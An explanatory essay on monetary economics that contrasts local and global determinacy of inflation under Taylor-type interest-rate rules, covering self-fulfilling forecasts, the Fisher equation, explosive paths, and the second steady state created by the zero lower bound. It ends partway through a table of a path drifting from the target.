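# Local determinacy and global multiplicity: why a forecast can be the only self-consistent one nearby but not the only one

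## Interest-rate rules and forecasts that help bring about what they forecast

When people's expectations help to cause what they expect, more than one set of expectations can turn out to be right. Monetary economists have studied this problem for decades, because expected inflation affects actual inflation and a central bank wants its policy to allow only one outcome. Much of their work concerns interest-rate rules, which are formulas for changing the central bank's interest rate as inflation rises or falls. They ask whether, under such a rule, exactly one inflation forecast would come true. The same question arises for any forecaster, including an AI, whose audience acts on its forecasts.

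### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Forecasts can be self-negating or self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning research on such effects, gives an example of each. A traffic forecast is self-negating when it announces that a road is clear and drivers fill the road in response. A video site's recommendation is self-fulfilling because the site puts a clip it predicts a visitor will like at the top of the page, where the visitor is more likely to watch it.

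As Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can undo itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to this kind of worry in a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon did so in a paper about elections, where voters may rally to the candidate whom the forecast puts ahead or to the one behind.

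In their argument, the outcome is a candidate's share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and each published forecast leads to a definite share. The outcome cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1. So if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one forecast from 0 to 1 will prove correct when published.

The *forecast map* is the function that takes a forecast to the outcome that follows when people believe it. When chance plays a part, the map takes a forecast to the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that is still accurate after it has affected events. Mathematically, it is a fixed point of the forecast map, a value that the map leaves unchanged.

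The 1954 result depends on continuity, and some critics doubt that social reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites one of them, Henshel, who concluded in 1995 that the theorem rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of markets under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

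Even where the theorem does apply, it guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast and puts no limit on how many there are. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three. A newspaper publishes the probability *p* of a run on a certain bank, and its readers take the figure into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes

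f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is exactly right if the newspaper prints it. Other forecasts are slightly wrong. If the newspaper prints 30%, the true probability becomes about 25%, and if it prints 70%, it becomes about 72%.

If a newspaper always printed 90%, its record would not show that 10% had been available. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer any of the three forecasts, although the bank's depositors would surely have a preference. Perdomo proves the stronger result that a predictor can match the probabilities of the outcomes exactly and still explain none of the variation in the outcomes. This would happen if a forecast of 50% turned a nearly settled matter into a coin toss.

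### Expected inflation

People's inflation forecasts have effects even if nobody publishes them, because people use them whenever they agree today on a future payment.

Loans are the simplest case. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 4% gets back $104. If prices rise by 2% in the meantime, the $104 will buy roughly what $102 buys now, so the lender has gained about 2% in purchasing power. The 4% is the *nominal* interest rate and the 2% is the *real* one. If both sides come to expect inflation of 5%, a loan at 4% means a loss for the lender, who will want about 7% to be as well off as before. The relation is called the Fisher equation:

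nominal rate = real rate + expected inflation, or i = r + πᵉ,

where πᵉ is the inflation that people expect over the life of the loan.

Expected inflation also raises prices directly. A firm that sets its prices for some time ahead will charge more now if it expects its costs and its competitors' prices to rise. When many firms do this, they cause inflation. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, counts such forward-looking price-setting among the basic ingredients of new-Keynesian models, the models in which economists have mostly studied interest-rate rules. He also shows that the main issues about uniqueness arise even in a model without it, where prices adjust freely and the real rate is constant.

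To model where expectations come from, economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which John Muth introduced in 1961. Under this assumption, people expect, on average, what the model implies will happen, given what they know, and their mistakes average out to zero. If the model contains no chance events, this becomes *perfect foresight*, and people's expectations are correct. Muth built on the 1954 proofs, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, though both Modigliani and Simon were later critical of rational expectations. Under either assumption, the expectations in the model are a self-consistent forecast that everybody holds without anyone having to announce it.

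Inflation this year depends on what people expect for next year, and inflation next year will depend on what they then expect for the year after, so a forecast of inflation has to be a *path*, a sequence of values over time, which in these models runs on forever. On an *equilibrium path*, everyone makes the best choices they can given their expectations, and those expectations come true. The simplest equilibrium paths stay constant at a *steady state*, a set of values that last once the economy has reached them and people expect them to last.

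### The rule and its floor

The best-known interest-rate rule comes from Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*. It prescribes a value for the federal funds rate, the short-term rate that the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, uses as its instrument:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2.

Here *r* is the nominal funds rate, *p* is inflation over the past four quarters, and *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. The first *2* is the inflation target, and the second is the real interest rate that Taylor assumed for normal times. With inflation at 2% and output on trend, the rule gives a funds rate of 4%.

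Taylor chose round numbers for ease of discussion and was surprised at how closely the formula matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992, except in 1987, when the Fed cut rates after the stock-market crash. He did not want anyone to apply it mechanically. Nelson's *From Friedman to Taylor* (2025) describes how the rule became increasingly common in discussions among researchers and policymakers over the following years.

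Inflation appears twice in the formula, once with a weight of 1 and once with a weight of 0.5, so the funds rate moves by one and a half points for each point of inflation. A rule is *active* if it moves the nominal rate by more than one point per point of inflation, and *passive* if it moves it by less. The advice that central banks should use an active rule is called the *Taylor principle*. In its *Principles for the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, the Federal Reserve explains this advice in terms of borrowing costs. If inflation rises from 2% to 3% and the nominal rate rises by only half a point, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, just when the central bank wants people to borrow and spend less. If the nominal rate rises by a point and a half, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, spending slows, and firms raise their prices less.

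A stripped-down version of Taylor's rule will serve as the standard example from here on. Output stays on trend, the real rate is always 2%, the inflation target is 2%, and the central bank sets

i = 4 + 1.5 × (inflation − 2), but never below 0.

Each period lasts a year. The constant real rate simplifies the arithmetic, but it also removes the channel in the Federal Reserve's explanation, because the central bank in this example cannot raise the real cost of borrowing. It can affect only the link between current inflation and the inflation people expect next year.

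That link comes from combining the rule with the Fisher equation, as Cochrane does. Lenders and borrowers will agree only on a nominal rate of 2% plus expected inflation, and the central bank sets the nominal rate by its formula. Both hold at once only if, as long as the floor plays no part,

expected inflation next year = 2 + 1.5 × (inflation this year − 2).

If people expect 3% inflation next year, the nominal rate must be 5%, and the central bank sets that rate only if inflation this year is about 2.67%. A different expectation would go with a different inflation rate now, so the forecast helps determine the outcome. If people expect 2%, inflation this year is also 2% and the nominal rate is 4%. The same can happen every year after that, so the target is a steady state.

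The floor in the rule stands for the *zero lower bound* on nominal interest rates. Cash pays no interest but keeps its nominal value, so savers can hold banknotes instead of paying to lend. The bound is not exactly zero in practice, because storing large amounts of cash is costly, and some central banks outside the United States have set rates modestly below zero, as the Federal Reserve notes in *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them*. The Federal Reserve still treats a rate materially below zero as infeasible. This constraint mattered in 2009, when four of the five rules it compares there, all those without a built-in floor, prescribed a rate lower than it could set.

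In the standard example, the central bank's rate reaches its floor when inflation falls to about −0.67% a year. The table gives the rate at several values of inflation and the expected inflation that the Fisher equation implies for each.

| Inflation this year | Rate by the formula alone | Rate with the floor | Expected inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
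| 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0% | 1% | 1% | −1% |
| −1% | −0.5% | 0% | −2% |

Once the interest rate is at zero, the central bank cannot cut it further when inflation falls. A rule that is active around the target is therefore passive when inflation is far enough below it. Benhabib, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (1999), in *The Perils of Taylor Rules*, drew attention to this switch, which gives the model a second steady state at low inflation. Earlier work had mostly ignored the zero floor and studied only paths on which inflation stays near the target forever.

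### Two questions about uniqueness

Economists often defend an active rule by proving that the target is the only equilibrium nearby. In the standard example, this means that inflation stays within some small distance of 2% forever on only one equilibrium path, the one where it is always 2%. This property is called *local determinacy*. *Global determinacy* is the stronger property that there is only one equilibrium path, even counting paths that move far from the target.

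In the bank-run example, 10% is the only self-consistent forecast locally, among forecasts below 50%, but not globally, and drawing the whole curve quickly shows the other two. A path of inflation cannot be checked in the same way because it has a value for every future year, and two paths are near each other only if they are close in all of those years. Paths that start almost at the same point can be far apart ten years later.

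This leaves two questions about the rule. First, what exactly does a proof that the target is the only equilibrium nearby establish, especially about a path that starts near the target and then leaves? Second, what would it take to prove that the target is the only equilibrium anywhere?

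## What local determinacy establishes

In the standard example, whether the target is the only equilibrium nearby depends on one number, the 1.5 by which the central bank multiplies the gap between inflation and its target. Call that gap *g*, measured in percentage points, and leave the floor on interest rates aside for now. Under perfect foresight, next year's inflation is the inflation that people expect, so the rule and the Fisher equation together give

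next year's g = 1.5 × this year's g.

If *g* is zero, it stays at zero, but any other gap grows by half every year. When inflation starts at 2.01%, it reaches about 2.6% after ten years and about 35% after twenty. Starting closer to the target only delays the divergence. Every path except the constant one eventually leaves any band around 2%, however narrow, and this is enough to prove local determinacy in this example.

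### How a growing gap selects a path

An engineer would call such a steady state unstable and expect the slightest disturbance to carry the system away from it. Economists read the same equation differently because inflation in this model is a *jump variable*, which means that its starting value depends on expectations and not on past inflation. For each possible starting value, the equation gives the later inflation rates that people would have to expect. Those expectations stay near the 2% target only if inflation starts at exactly 2%.

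Suppose instead that the central bank moves its rate by only 0.8 points per point of inflation. The gap between inflation and the target then shrinks by a fifth each year. Inflation that starts at 3% falls to 2.8%, then to 2.64%, and is about 2.1% after ten years. Inflation that starts at 1% or 2.5% also moves back toward the target, and every path that begins inside the band stays inside it. All of these paths meet the equilibrium conditions, so the passive rule does not determine this year's inflation.

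Chance events add further equilibria because, as Cochrane notes, inflation can differ from what people expected by any random amount that averages zero. Economists call such surprises *sunspots* when their only cause is people's belief in them. With a slope of 0.8, the effect of each surprise fades, so small surprises can keep inflation moving around the target indefinitely. If the slope is 1.5, the effect grows, and only the path without sunspots stays near the target.

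Local determinacy matters to economists because it gives them a definite prediction when policy changes. Suppose the central bank sets its rate half a point above the formula for one year, and everyone knows that it will then return to the formula. Next year's *g* must equal 1.5 times this year's *g*, plus 0.5. Inflation will be on target next year, and stay there, only if this year's *g* is minus one third. The model therefore predicts that inflation drops at once to about 1.67%. This calculation is the simplest case of a general formula in Cochrane's article. With a slope of 0.8, the model gives no such prediction, because inflation returns to the target from any value of *g* this year.

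This mechanism differs from the Federal Reserve's borrowing-cost explanation of the Taylor principle, which Cochrane calls "old-Keynesian". In old-Keynesian models an active rule makes gaps shrink, while in new-Keynesian models it makes them grow. In a new-Keynesian model, even a rule that nobody would describe as stabilizing inflation can leave only one path near the target. For example, if the central bank cut its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, a gap of 1 point would become −1.5 the next year, then 2.25, then −3.375.

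The proof also relies on what the central bank would do if inflation left the target, which never happens on the target path. Inflation there is 2% every year, so the interest rate is 4% every year, whether the slope is 1.5 or 0.8. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, gives this as the reason economists cannot recover the slope from equilibrium data in the baseline new-Keynesian model.

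### The result with its qualifiers

The result covers only paths on which inflation stays within some distance *d* of the target in every future year. If *d* is one point, the path that starts at 2.01% stays inside the band for eleven years and leaves in the twelfth, so it does not contradict the result.

Local determinacy is also usually established with approximate equations. The rule in the example is a straight line apart from its floor, so its slope is the same at every inflation rate above the floor. Most models have curved equations, which economists usually *linearise* by replacing each curve with its tangent at the steady state. The tangent is a good approximation near the steady state but may be a very bad one farther away. We cannot infer a curved rule's slope at −1% or 50% inflation from its slope at 2%.

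When a model has several variables, economists count *eigenvalues* instead of checking one slope. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a combination of the variables grows or shrinks each period. The usual test, which Olivier Blanchard and Charles Kahn published in 1980, requires as many growing combinations as jump variables. Output and inflation are both jump variables in the standard new-Keynesian model of spending, price-setting and interest rates, and Cochrane confirms that an active rule makes both combinations grow.

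Local determinacy depends on the model as well as the policy rule, and an active rule does not ensure it in every model. *Self-fulfilling fluctuations in HANK economies* (Acharya and Benhabib, 2024) studies economies whose households differ and face individual risks. If those risks become even mildly worse in bad times, several bounded equilibria exist, however strongly the central bank reacts to inflation.

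### Four claims about uniqueness

Economists may call an equilibrium unique and mean any of four things:

- **One steady state.** Only one constant inflation rate can last.
- **One path that stays near the steady state.** This is local determinacy.
- **One bounded path.** Only one equilibrium path keeps inflation within fixed limits forever, however wide the limits are.
- **One equilibrium path of any kind.** This is global determinacy.

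The two rules above, still without a floor, show how the claims can come apart.

| Claim | Slope 1.5 | Slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One steady state | True | True |
| One path that stays near it | True | False |
| One bounded path | True | False |
| One equilibrium path of any kind | True only if exploding paths are not equilibria | False |

Global determinacy implies everything else on the list. If there is only one bounded path, there is only one steady state, because a constant path is bounded. Local determinacy is much weaker, because it allows a second steady state far away and paths that leave the neighbourhood of the target and settle elsewhere. Cochrane distinguishes "bounded" from "locally bounded" equilibria for this reason. The distinction makes no difference in the straight-line equation with slope 1.5, because every path that leaves the neighbourhood is unbounded, which may be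 why it is easy to overlook.

### From one nearby path to one equilibrium

The usual inference from local to global determinacy has three premises:

1. Every path that satisfies the equations, except the target path, leaves the neighbourhood of the target.
2. Every path that leaves the neighbourhood explodes, so that inflation rises or falls without limit.
3. No exploding path is an equilibrium.

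If all three are true, the target path is the only equilibrium. The local proof shows only that other paths leave the area near the target. In the straight-line equation, those paths then explode. Benhabib and colleagues point out that earlier authors had implicitly assumed the same for the economy as a whole, but this fails for some downward paths once interest rates have a floor. The claim that no exploding path is an equilibrium needs a separate economic argument. That claim is best tested on upward paths, because the floor does not affect them.

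### Can inflation rise forever?

Suppose inflation starts at 3%. It rises to 3.5% the next year and 4.25% the year after. Ten years from the start, it is about 60%, and the central bank's interest rate is about 90%. Inflation the following year will be about 88%, so lenders still earn 2% in real terms. Output and consumption are the same as on the target path. No one can gain by acting differently in any single year.

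Households must also satisfy the *transversality condition*, which requires the discounted value of their wealth to approach zero in the indefinite future. A household whose wealth grew forever at the real interest rate would violate it, because it would be saving for purchases it never makes and could do better by spending some of the money. If rising inflation made wealth grow this way, economists could rule out that inflation path.

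Cochrane shows that an explosive inflation path need not violate the transversality condition. Household wealth in his model includes government bonds, and his tax policy keeps their real value constant. Suppose the bonds due this year are worth 100 baskets of goods. The government repays 1.96 baskets from a budget surplus and borrows again to repay the other 98.04. At a real interest rate of 2%, it will owe 100 baskets next year, whether prices rise by 3% or by 300%. The discounted value of 100 baskets shrinks towards zero as the date gets further away, so the transversality condition holds. A different fiscal policy could exclude the path, but the interest-rate rule alone does not.

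He concludes that household optimality rules out explosions in real quantities but not in the price level. The exploding solutions that economists routinely discard when they price shares or bonds involve the real value of somebody's assets, so the owner would have a reason to sell. On the path of ever-rising inflation, by contrast, supply equals demand every year, and there is no pressure on prices that would bring inflation back to 2%.

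Some economists defend the target because they find the other paths implausible. Cochrane quotes Michael Woodford, who argued in 2003 that inflation can start slightly above the target only if people already expect it to be much further above later on, and that expectations would not easily change so much. In the standard example, 2.01% inflation this year does require people to expect about 35% in twenty years. Cochrane replies that people in the model know that the central bank will always answer a rise in inflation with a larger rise in the nominal rate, and that the real rate will never change. Higher nominal rates can then only mean higher inflation, and he would "confidently expect hyperinflation" if he lived there. In his view, anyone who finds that forecast absurd does not believe the model. Woodford may still be right about which expectations actual people will form, but that is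 an added judgment, and it does not show that the other paths fail to be equilibria.

Other economists have openly added a requirement. McCallum (2009), in *Inflation determination with Taylor rules*, accepts that the usual logic does not exclude explosive inflation, and proposes counting an equilibrium as plausible only if people could learn to expect it. Minford and Srinivasan (2011), in *Ruling out unstable equilibria in New Keynesian models*, would add a condition on inflation in the far future to the model to stop bubbles. Either requirement may be reasonable, but neither follows from local determinacy.

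### Sticky prices and the limit on output

Cochrane worked out his full nonlinear model for an economy with constant output. He conceded that he had not done the same for an economy with sticky prices, which firms cannot adjust freely, and that output there might also explode.

In the linear version of the sticky-price model, if inflation explodes, output generally does too. The inflation gap this period equals β times the gap people expect next period, plus γ times the output gap (the gap between output and its normal level), where β is slightly below 1. If the inflation gap grows by a factor λ each period, the output gap must be (1 − βλ)/γ times the inflation gap, so it also grows without limit unless βλ equals exactly 1. *Ruling out unstable New Keynesian equilibria* (Hatcher, 2026) likewise finds that exploding inflation implies exploding real variables in the basic linear model, except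 in a knife-edge case. However, a linear model places no limit on what the economy can produce, so it cannot show whether such a path is physically possible.

Piergallini (2026), in *Fiscal Dominance and Global Determinacy*, a paper dated October 2026, keeps the curved equations and includes a limit on output. Households in his model have a fixed amount of time, and additional work becomes intolerably unpleasant as they approach the point of using all of it. They also run the firms, and changing prices faster or slower than the target rate is costly to them. Time is continuous, and two equations describe output and inflation:

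growth rate of output = (real interest rate − r) / σ

change in inflation = r × (inflation − target) − Γ(output).

Here *r* is the rate at which households discount the future, and σ measures their reluctance to shift consumption between dates. The function Γ reflects the cost of production, which rises with output and goes to infinity as output approaches its maximum.

Now suppose inflation rose forever under an active rule. The nominal rate would rise faster than inflation, so the real rate would rise without limit. By the equation for output, households that can earn a high real return postpone consumption, so consumption and output must keep growing. As output nears its maximum, Γ becomes very large and the change in inflation turns negative. Inflation falls even though costs are high because firms in this model look ahead, and inflation today already reflects all the costs they expect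 from now on. As a period of very high costs passes, less of it remains ahead for inflation to reflect.

Piergallini turns this into a proof by bounding how long inflation can stay high. While inflation is above a given level, the value households place on additional consumption must fall at some minimum rate, but the limit on output restricts how far it can fall. Every period of high inflation must therefore end within a fixed time. Inflation can grow at most exponentially during that time, so it has an upper bound.

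Piergallini agrees with Cochrane that the transversality condition would hold on a path of ever-rising inflation. The real interest rate would climb so fast that the discounted value of government debt would vanish. He instead excludes the path because the economy could not produce the goods that households would have to consume.

The two results are compatible because they concern different economies. Inflation can rise forever without anyone consuming more if the real rate is constant, as in the standard example, but not if the central bank can raise the real rate and output has a maximum. It is less clear which model is the better guide to very high inflation. The capacity argument depends on the central bank keeping to an active rule at any inflation rate, and on the same formula giving the cost of changing prices at 3% inflation and at 3,000%. Cochrane warned in 2011 that standard assumptions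 about sticky prices are useful only when inflation is low, since firms change their prices more often when it is high. If prices became fully flexible at some point, the argument might no longer apply. Piergallini also leaves open whether his global results extend to Calvo pricing, the other common model of sticky prices, in which only some firms can change their prices at any time.

Even if the capacity argument is right, it rules out only the paths on which inflation rises without limit. In the same model, Piergallini finds equilibrium paths that begin arbitrarily close to the target and end at a steady state with lower inflation.

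## Why a zero bound creates a second steady state

In the standard example, the steady state with lower inflation is at −2%. If people expect prices to fall by 2% a year, lenders will accept a nominal rate of zero, which gives them a real return of 2%. The formula gives a nominal rate of −2%, so the central bank sets the rate at its floor of zero. That is the rate lenders require, so inflation can stay at −2% for as long as people expect it to.

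The existence of a second steady state depends little on the particular numbers. Benhabib and colleagues showed that under almost any rule a central bank would consider, a second inflation rate also satisfies the steady-state condition if the rule is active at the target and the interest rate cannot be negative.

### The proof

At a steady state, people expect inflation to stay where it is. Write R(π) for the nominal rate that the central bank sets when inflation is π, and r for the real rate. The Fisher equation then becomes

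R(π) = r + π.

On a graph with inflation on the horizontal axis and the nominal rate on the vertical axis, r + π is a straight line with a slope of one. It shows the nominal rate lenders require at each inflation rate if that inflation rate is going to last. The rule is a curve on the same graph, and a steady state must lie where the curve meets the line.

The proof has four premises:

1. Every steady state satisfies R(π) = r + π, with the same r.
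2. The rule is active at the target, so the curve is steeper than the line there.
3. The central bank never sets a negative rate.
4. The curve is continuous, or the central bank at least never lowers its rate as inflation rises.

Because the curve is steeper than the line at the target, it lies below the line when inflation is slightly under the target. At π = −r, the line has fallen to zero and the curve cannot be below zero, so the curve is on or above the line. Since the curve is continuous, it must meet the line at −r or somewhere between −r and the target.

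The curve may also have jumps, provided that the central bank never lowers its rate as inflation rises. Any jump is then upward as we move to the right, and the curve would need a downward jump to get from above the line to below it without touching it.

Since the curve passes from above the line to below it at the new crossing, it is flatter than the line there, and the rule is passive. (The exception is a curve that just touches the line, where the two slopes are equal.)

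The 1954 argument about election forecasts used continuity in much the same way, to show that limits on the vote share guarantee at least one self-consistent forecast. In this case we already know one, the target, and the steep slope at that point, together with the floor, guarantees another.

In the standard example, the second steady state is at −2% inflation whether the slope of the central bank's rule is 1.2, 1.5 or 5, because the interest rate is already at its floor there. The −2% is a slight approximation. Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, restate the result with the exact Fisher equation, which multiplies one plus the real rate by one plus inflation. By that formula, the second steady state is at −1.96%, and a rule needs a slope above 1.02 to count as active.

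### A rule that never reaches zero

The main example in Benhabib and colleagues is a smooth curve without a kink:

R(π) = R\* × e^((A/R\*)(π − π\*)).

Here π\* is the inflation target, R\* is the nominal rate at the target, and A is the slope of the rule there. They set R\* to 6% and π\* to 4.2%, the averages for American Treasury bills and inflation from 1960 to 1998, which leaves a real rate of 1.8%. For A they used Taylor's 1.5. In percentages per year, the rule is

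R = 6 × e^(0.25(π − 4.2)).

The slope of this curve is always a quarter of the interest rate (in percent), so the rule becomes less responsive as the rate falls. It is active only when the rate is above 4%, which happens when inflation is above about 2.6%. The second steady state is at 0.7% inflation, where the central bank sets the 2.5% rate that lenders require (1.8% plus 0.7% inflation). The slope there is about 0.63.

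The next table compares this curve with a straight-line rule that has the same target, the same slope at the target and a floor at zero.

| Inflation | Straight line with floor | Exponential rule | Rate lenders require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| 4.2% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
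| −1.8% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |

The two rules are hard to tell apart when inflation is between 3% and 5%, but the second steady state is at −1.8% under the straight-line rule and at 0.7% under the exponential rule. The slope at the target is therefore not enough to locate the second steady state.

Economists often call the second steady state a *liquidity trap*, but the name fits badly here because prices are still rising slowly and the central bank could still cut its rate by two and a half points. The floor has an effect only through the shape of the rule, which has to flatten out as inflation falls so that the rate stays above zero. A more aggressive rule of the same kind brings the second steady state closer to a typical liquidity trap. With A at 2, inflation there is about −0.6% and the interest rate is about 1.2%. As A falls towards 1, the two steady states move closer to each other, and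 they merge when A equals 1.

Bullard (2010), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, drew a version for policymakers in *Seven Faces of "The Peril"*. With a real rate of 0.5% and an inflation target of 2.3%, his curve crosses the Fisher line again at −0.5% inflation, where the nominal interest rate is practically zero. He also drew a linear policy rule without a floor, which crosses the Fisher line only once because it allows negative interest rates. An economist who uses only the linear rule misses the second steady state, an approach Bullard called "denial".

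### The remaining equilibrium conditions

A crossing on the graph satisfies the Fisher equation, but Benhabib and colleagues point out that a steady state must also satisfy the model's other equations. In the standard example, output is fixed, so there is little else to check. When prices are sticky, output must also be at a level where firms are willing to keep raising their prices at the lower rate.

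Their price-setting equation has the same form as Piergallini's. If inflation is constant, it requires

Γ(output) = r × (inflation − target).

With inflation below the target, the right-hand side is slightly negative, so output must be slightly below its level at the target steady state. Benhabib and colleagues show that exactly one such level of output exists if households are reluctant enough to shift consumption between dates, meaning that their intertemporal elasticity of substitution is below one. With the American numbers, the difference in output disappears in rounding.

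Households' wealth must also satisfy the transversality condition, and the model assumes that the government always adjusts taxes to ensure this. Under a different tax policy, a crossing on the graph might not be an equilibrium.

### Changing the floor or the rule

A floor below zero lowers inflation in the second steady state but does not remove that steady state. If the central bank in the standard example could cut its rate as far as −1%, inflation could settle at −3% instead of −2%. In general, a straight-line rule with a floor at *f* has its second steady state where inflation equals *f* − r.

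The floor can also come from policy rather than cash. Alstadheim and Henderson (2004), in *Price-Level Determinacy, Lower Bounds on the Nominal Interest Rate, and Liquidity Traps*, consider a central bank that chooses to keep its rate at or above some minimum, perhaps so that money-market funds can cover their costs. If the central bank in the standard example refused to go below 1%, inflation in the second steady state would be −1%. The bank could still cut further, but people would correctly expect it not to.

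A passive rule can avoid the second crossing. With a slope of 0.8, the central bank would set a rate of 0.8% when inflation is −2%, which is more than the 0% that lenders require, and the curve meets the line only at the target. But many equilibrium paths then stay near the target, for the reasons given in the previous section. Under the other premises of the proof, a central bank can therefore have a single steady state or a single path near its target, but not both.

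The central bank could avoid this choice by raising its rate when inflation is very low. Alstadheim and Henderson work out a rule of this kind. In the standard example, the central bank would follow the usual formula until it gave zero or less, and would then set a rate of, say, 5%. Inflation of −2% could no longer last, because lenders and borrowers agree on 5% only if they expect inflation of 3%.

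Benhabib and colleagues had noticed that such a rule can have a single crossing, but they set it aside as irrelevant because they found it implausible that a central bank would suddenly raise interest rates while inflation was falling. On the Federal Reserve's borrowing-cost view, doing so would make loans more expensive just when spending was weak. The proposal also relies on a disputed assumption. Once inflation is at 3%, the usual formula applies again and inflation keeps rising. Alstadheim and Henderson assume that inflation cannot rise forever, a claim Cochrane rejected for economies of this type. Without that assumption, their rule replaces a path that ends in deflation with one that ends in hyperinflation.

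### If the real rate changes

The proof treats r as the same at both steady states. Most models imply this because households keep their consumption constant only if the real interest rate exactly compensates them for waiting. That rate depends on their impatience, not on inflation.

If the real rate that can last does vary with inflation, the straight line on the graph becomes a curve. The proof still works if this curve falls to zero somewhere below the target and the rule is steeper than the curve at the target. Suppose the real rate in the standard example rises by half a point for each point that inflation falls. Lenders then require a nominal rate of 3 + 0.5π, which reaches zero at −6% inflation, the second steady state. A moderate change in the real rate only moves the second crossing. To prevent it, the real rate would have to keep rising about as fast as inflation falls, so that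 lenders always require a rate above the floor.

More importantly in practice, a variable real rate means that an economy can also get stuck at the floor for a different reason. Cuba-Borda and Singh (2019), in *Understanding Persistent Stagnation*, compare the trap that Benhabib and colleagues described with *secular stagnation*, a lasting weakness of demand that pushes the required real rate down until the floor stops the central bank from following it. They modify households' choice between saving and spending so that a higher steady-state real rate goes with lower output, which lets them study both cases in one model. In their model, the steady state with secular stagnation is locally determinate, while the trap created by expectations is not. A long period of zero interest rates therefore does not by itself show that expectations have moved the economy to a second steady state.

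### Without a floor

A central bank might try to remove the second steady state by promising to follow its formula even when that means a negative interest rate. The rule would then be a straight line, and the only steady state would be at the target. People might not believe the promise, because at a negative rate anyone could borrow money, hold it as cash and make an unlimited profit at the government's expense. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2009), in *Liquidity traps with global Taylor Rules*, find that even if people did believe it, self-fulfilling traps would still be possible in several standard models.

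In their basic model, households value money balances as well as consumption, and each household's choice between spending now and later requires that

growth rate of the marginal value of consumption = r − real interest rate.

The marginal value of consumption is what a little more of it is worth to the household. In the standard example this never changes, so the real rate must always equal r. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe instead assume that money and consumption are *complements*, meaning that a household with more money values additional consumption more. The marginal value of consumption can then rise while consumption stays constant, as long as money balances keep growing. Households want larger balances as the nominal rate falls, because they give up less interest by holding money.

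If the nominal rate starts somewhat below its target level and people expect it to keep falling, then in the standard example it approaches zero without reaching it, and inflation falls towards −0.67%, the value at which the formula gives zero. The real rate falls from near 2% towards 0.67%, so the marginal value of consumption eventually grows by about 1.33% a year. Households' growing money balances make this possible. Although inflation keeps approaching −0.67%, that value is not a steady state, because at the steady-state real rate of 2% it would require a nominal rate of 1.33%, not zero.

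This result needs several assumptions besides complementarity. Households' demand for money must grow without limit as the nominal rate approaches zero. Each further cut in the rate must also have a larger proportional effect on the marginal value of consumption, so that the rate falls more and more slowly and never reaches zero. The government must again adjust taxes so that the transversality condition holds on every path.

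The trap disappears if money balances do not affect the marginal value of consumption, because the real rate is then constant and only the target satisfies the rule. It can also disappear if households have no use for money beyond some amount. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe show this with a model in which people need cash for some purchases and can use credit for others.

For an economy with sticky prices, they give a numerical example rather than a general proof. In the example, growing money balances make income so valuable that people work more and more, until they have almost no leisure left. This is strange because we expect people to work less in a slump.

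These are strong assumptions, and Benhabib and colleagues note that research on interest-rate rules usually assumes that money has no effect on the marginal value of consumption. The crossing created by the floor does not depend on such details, so that finding is much more robust. The later finding still matters for anyone trying to prove global determinacy, because it shows that paths can lead away from the target even when there is no other steady state. Multiplicity can have other sources. *Bounds on price-setting* (2021) finds that arbitrarily bad equilibria are possible under any interest-rate rule, with or without a floor, if taxes always adjust to keep the government solvent.

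### Two steady states without a path between them

Two steady states can exist without a path that joins them, just as paths can leave the target without reaching a second steady state. The crossings on the graph show that inflation can stay forever at either the target or the lower rate, but not that an economy near the target could drift to the lower rate.

Inflation cannot slide from one steady state to the other in a simple model where prices are flexible, time is continuous and money has no effect on the marginal value of consumption. The real rate in that model always equals r, and people's expected inflation over the next instant equals current inflation, so R(π) = r + π must hold at every moment and not only at a steady state. Inflation can therefore be at either crossing but never between them. In the flexible-price model of Benhabib and colleagues, such a slide is possible only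 because they assume that money and consumption are complements.

They also thought it would be naive to call active rules destabilising merely because two steady states exist. Inflation in the data moves smoothly, so sudden jumps between two levels explain its ups and downs poorly, and central banks do not keep switching between active and passive policy. Their case against active rules depends on showing that inflation can start close to the target and move gradually to the lower steady state, with everyone's expectations correct along the way.

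## Paths that start near the target and end at the zero bound

In the standard example, suppose inflation this year is 1.9%, 0.1 percentage points below the target. The central bank's formula gives a nominal rate of 3.85%, and lenders will accept that rate only if they expect inflation of 1.85% next year. Under perfect foresight they are right, so inflation next year is 1.85%. The table shows the results of repeating this calculation each year until inflation stops changing.

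| Year | Inflation | Interest rate | Expected inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90% | 3.85% | 1.85% |
| 2 | 1.85% | 3.78% | 1.78% |
| 3 | 1.78% | 3.66% | 1.66% |
| 4 | 1.66% | 3.49% | 1.49% |
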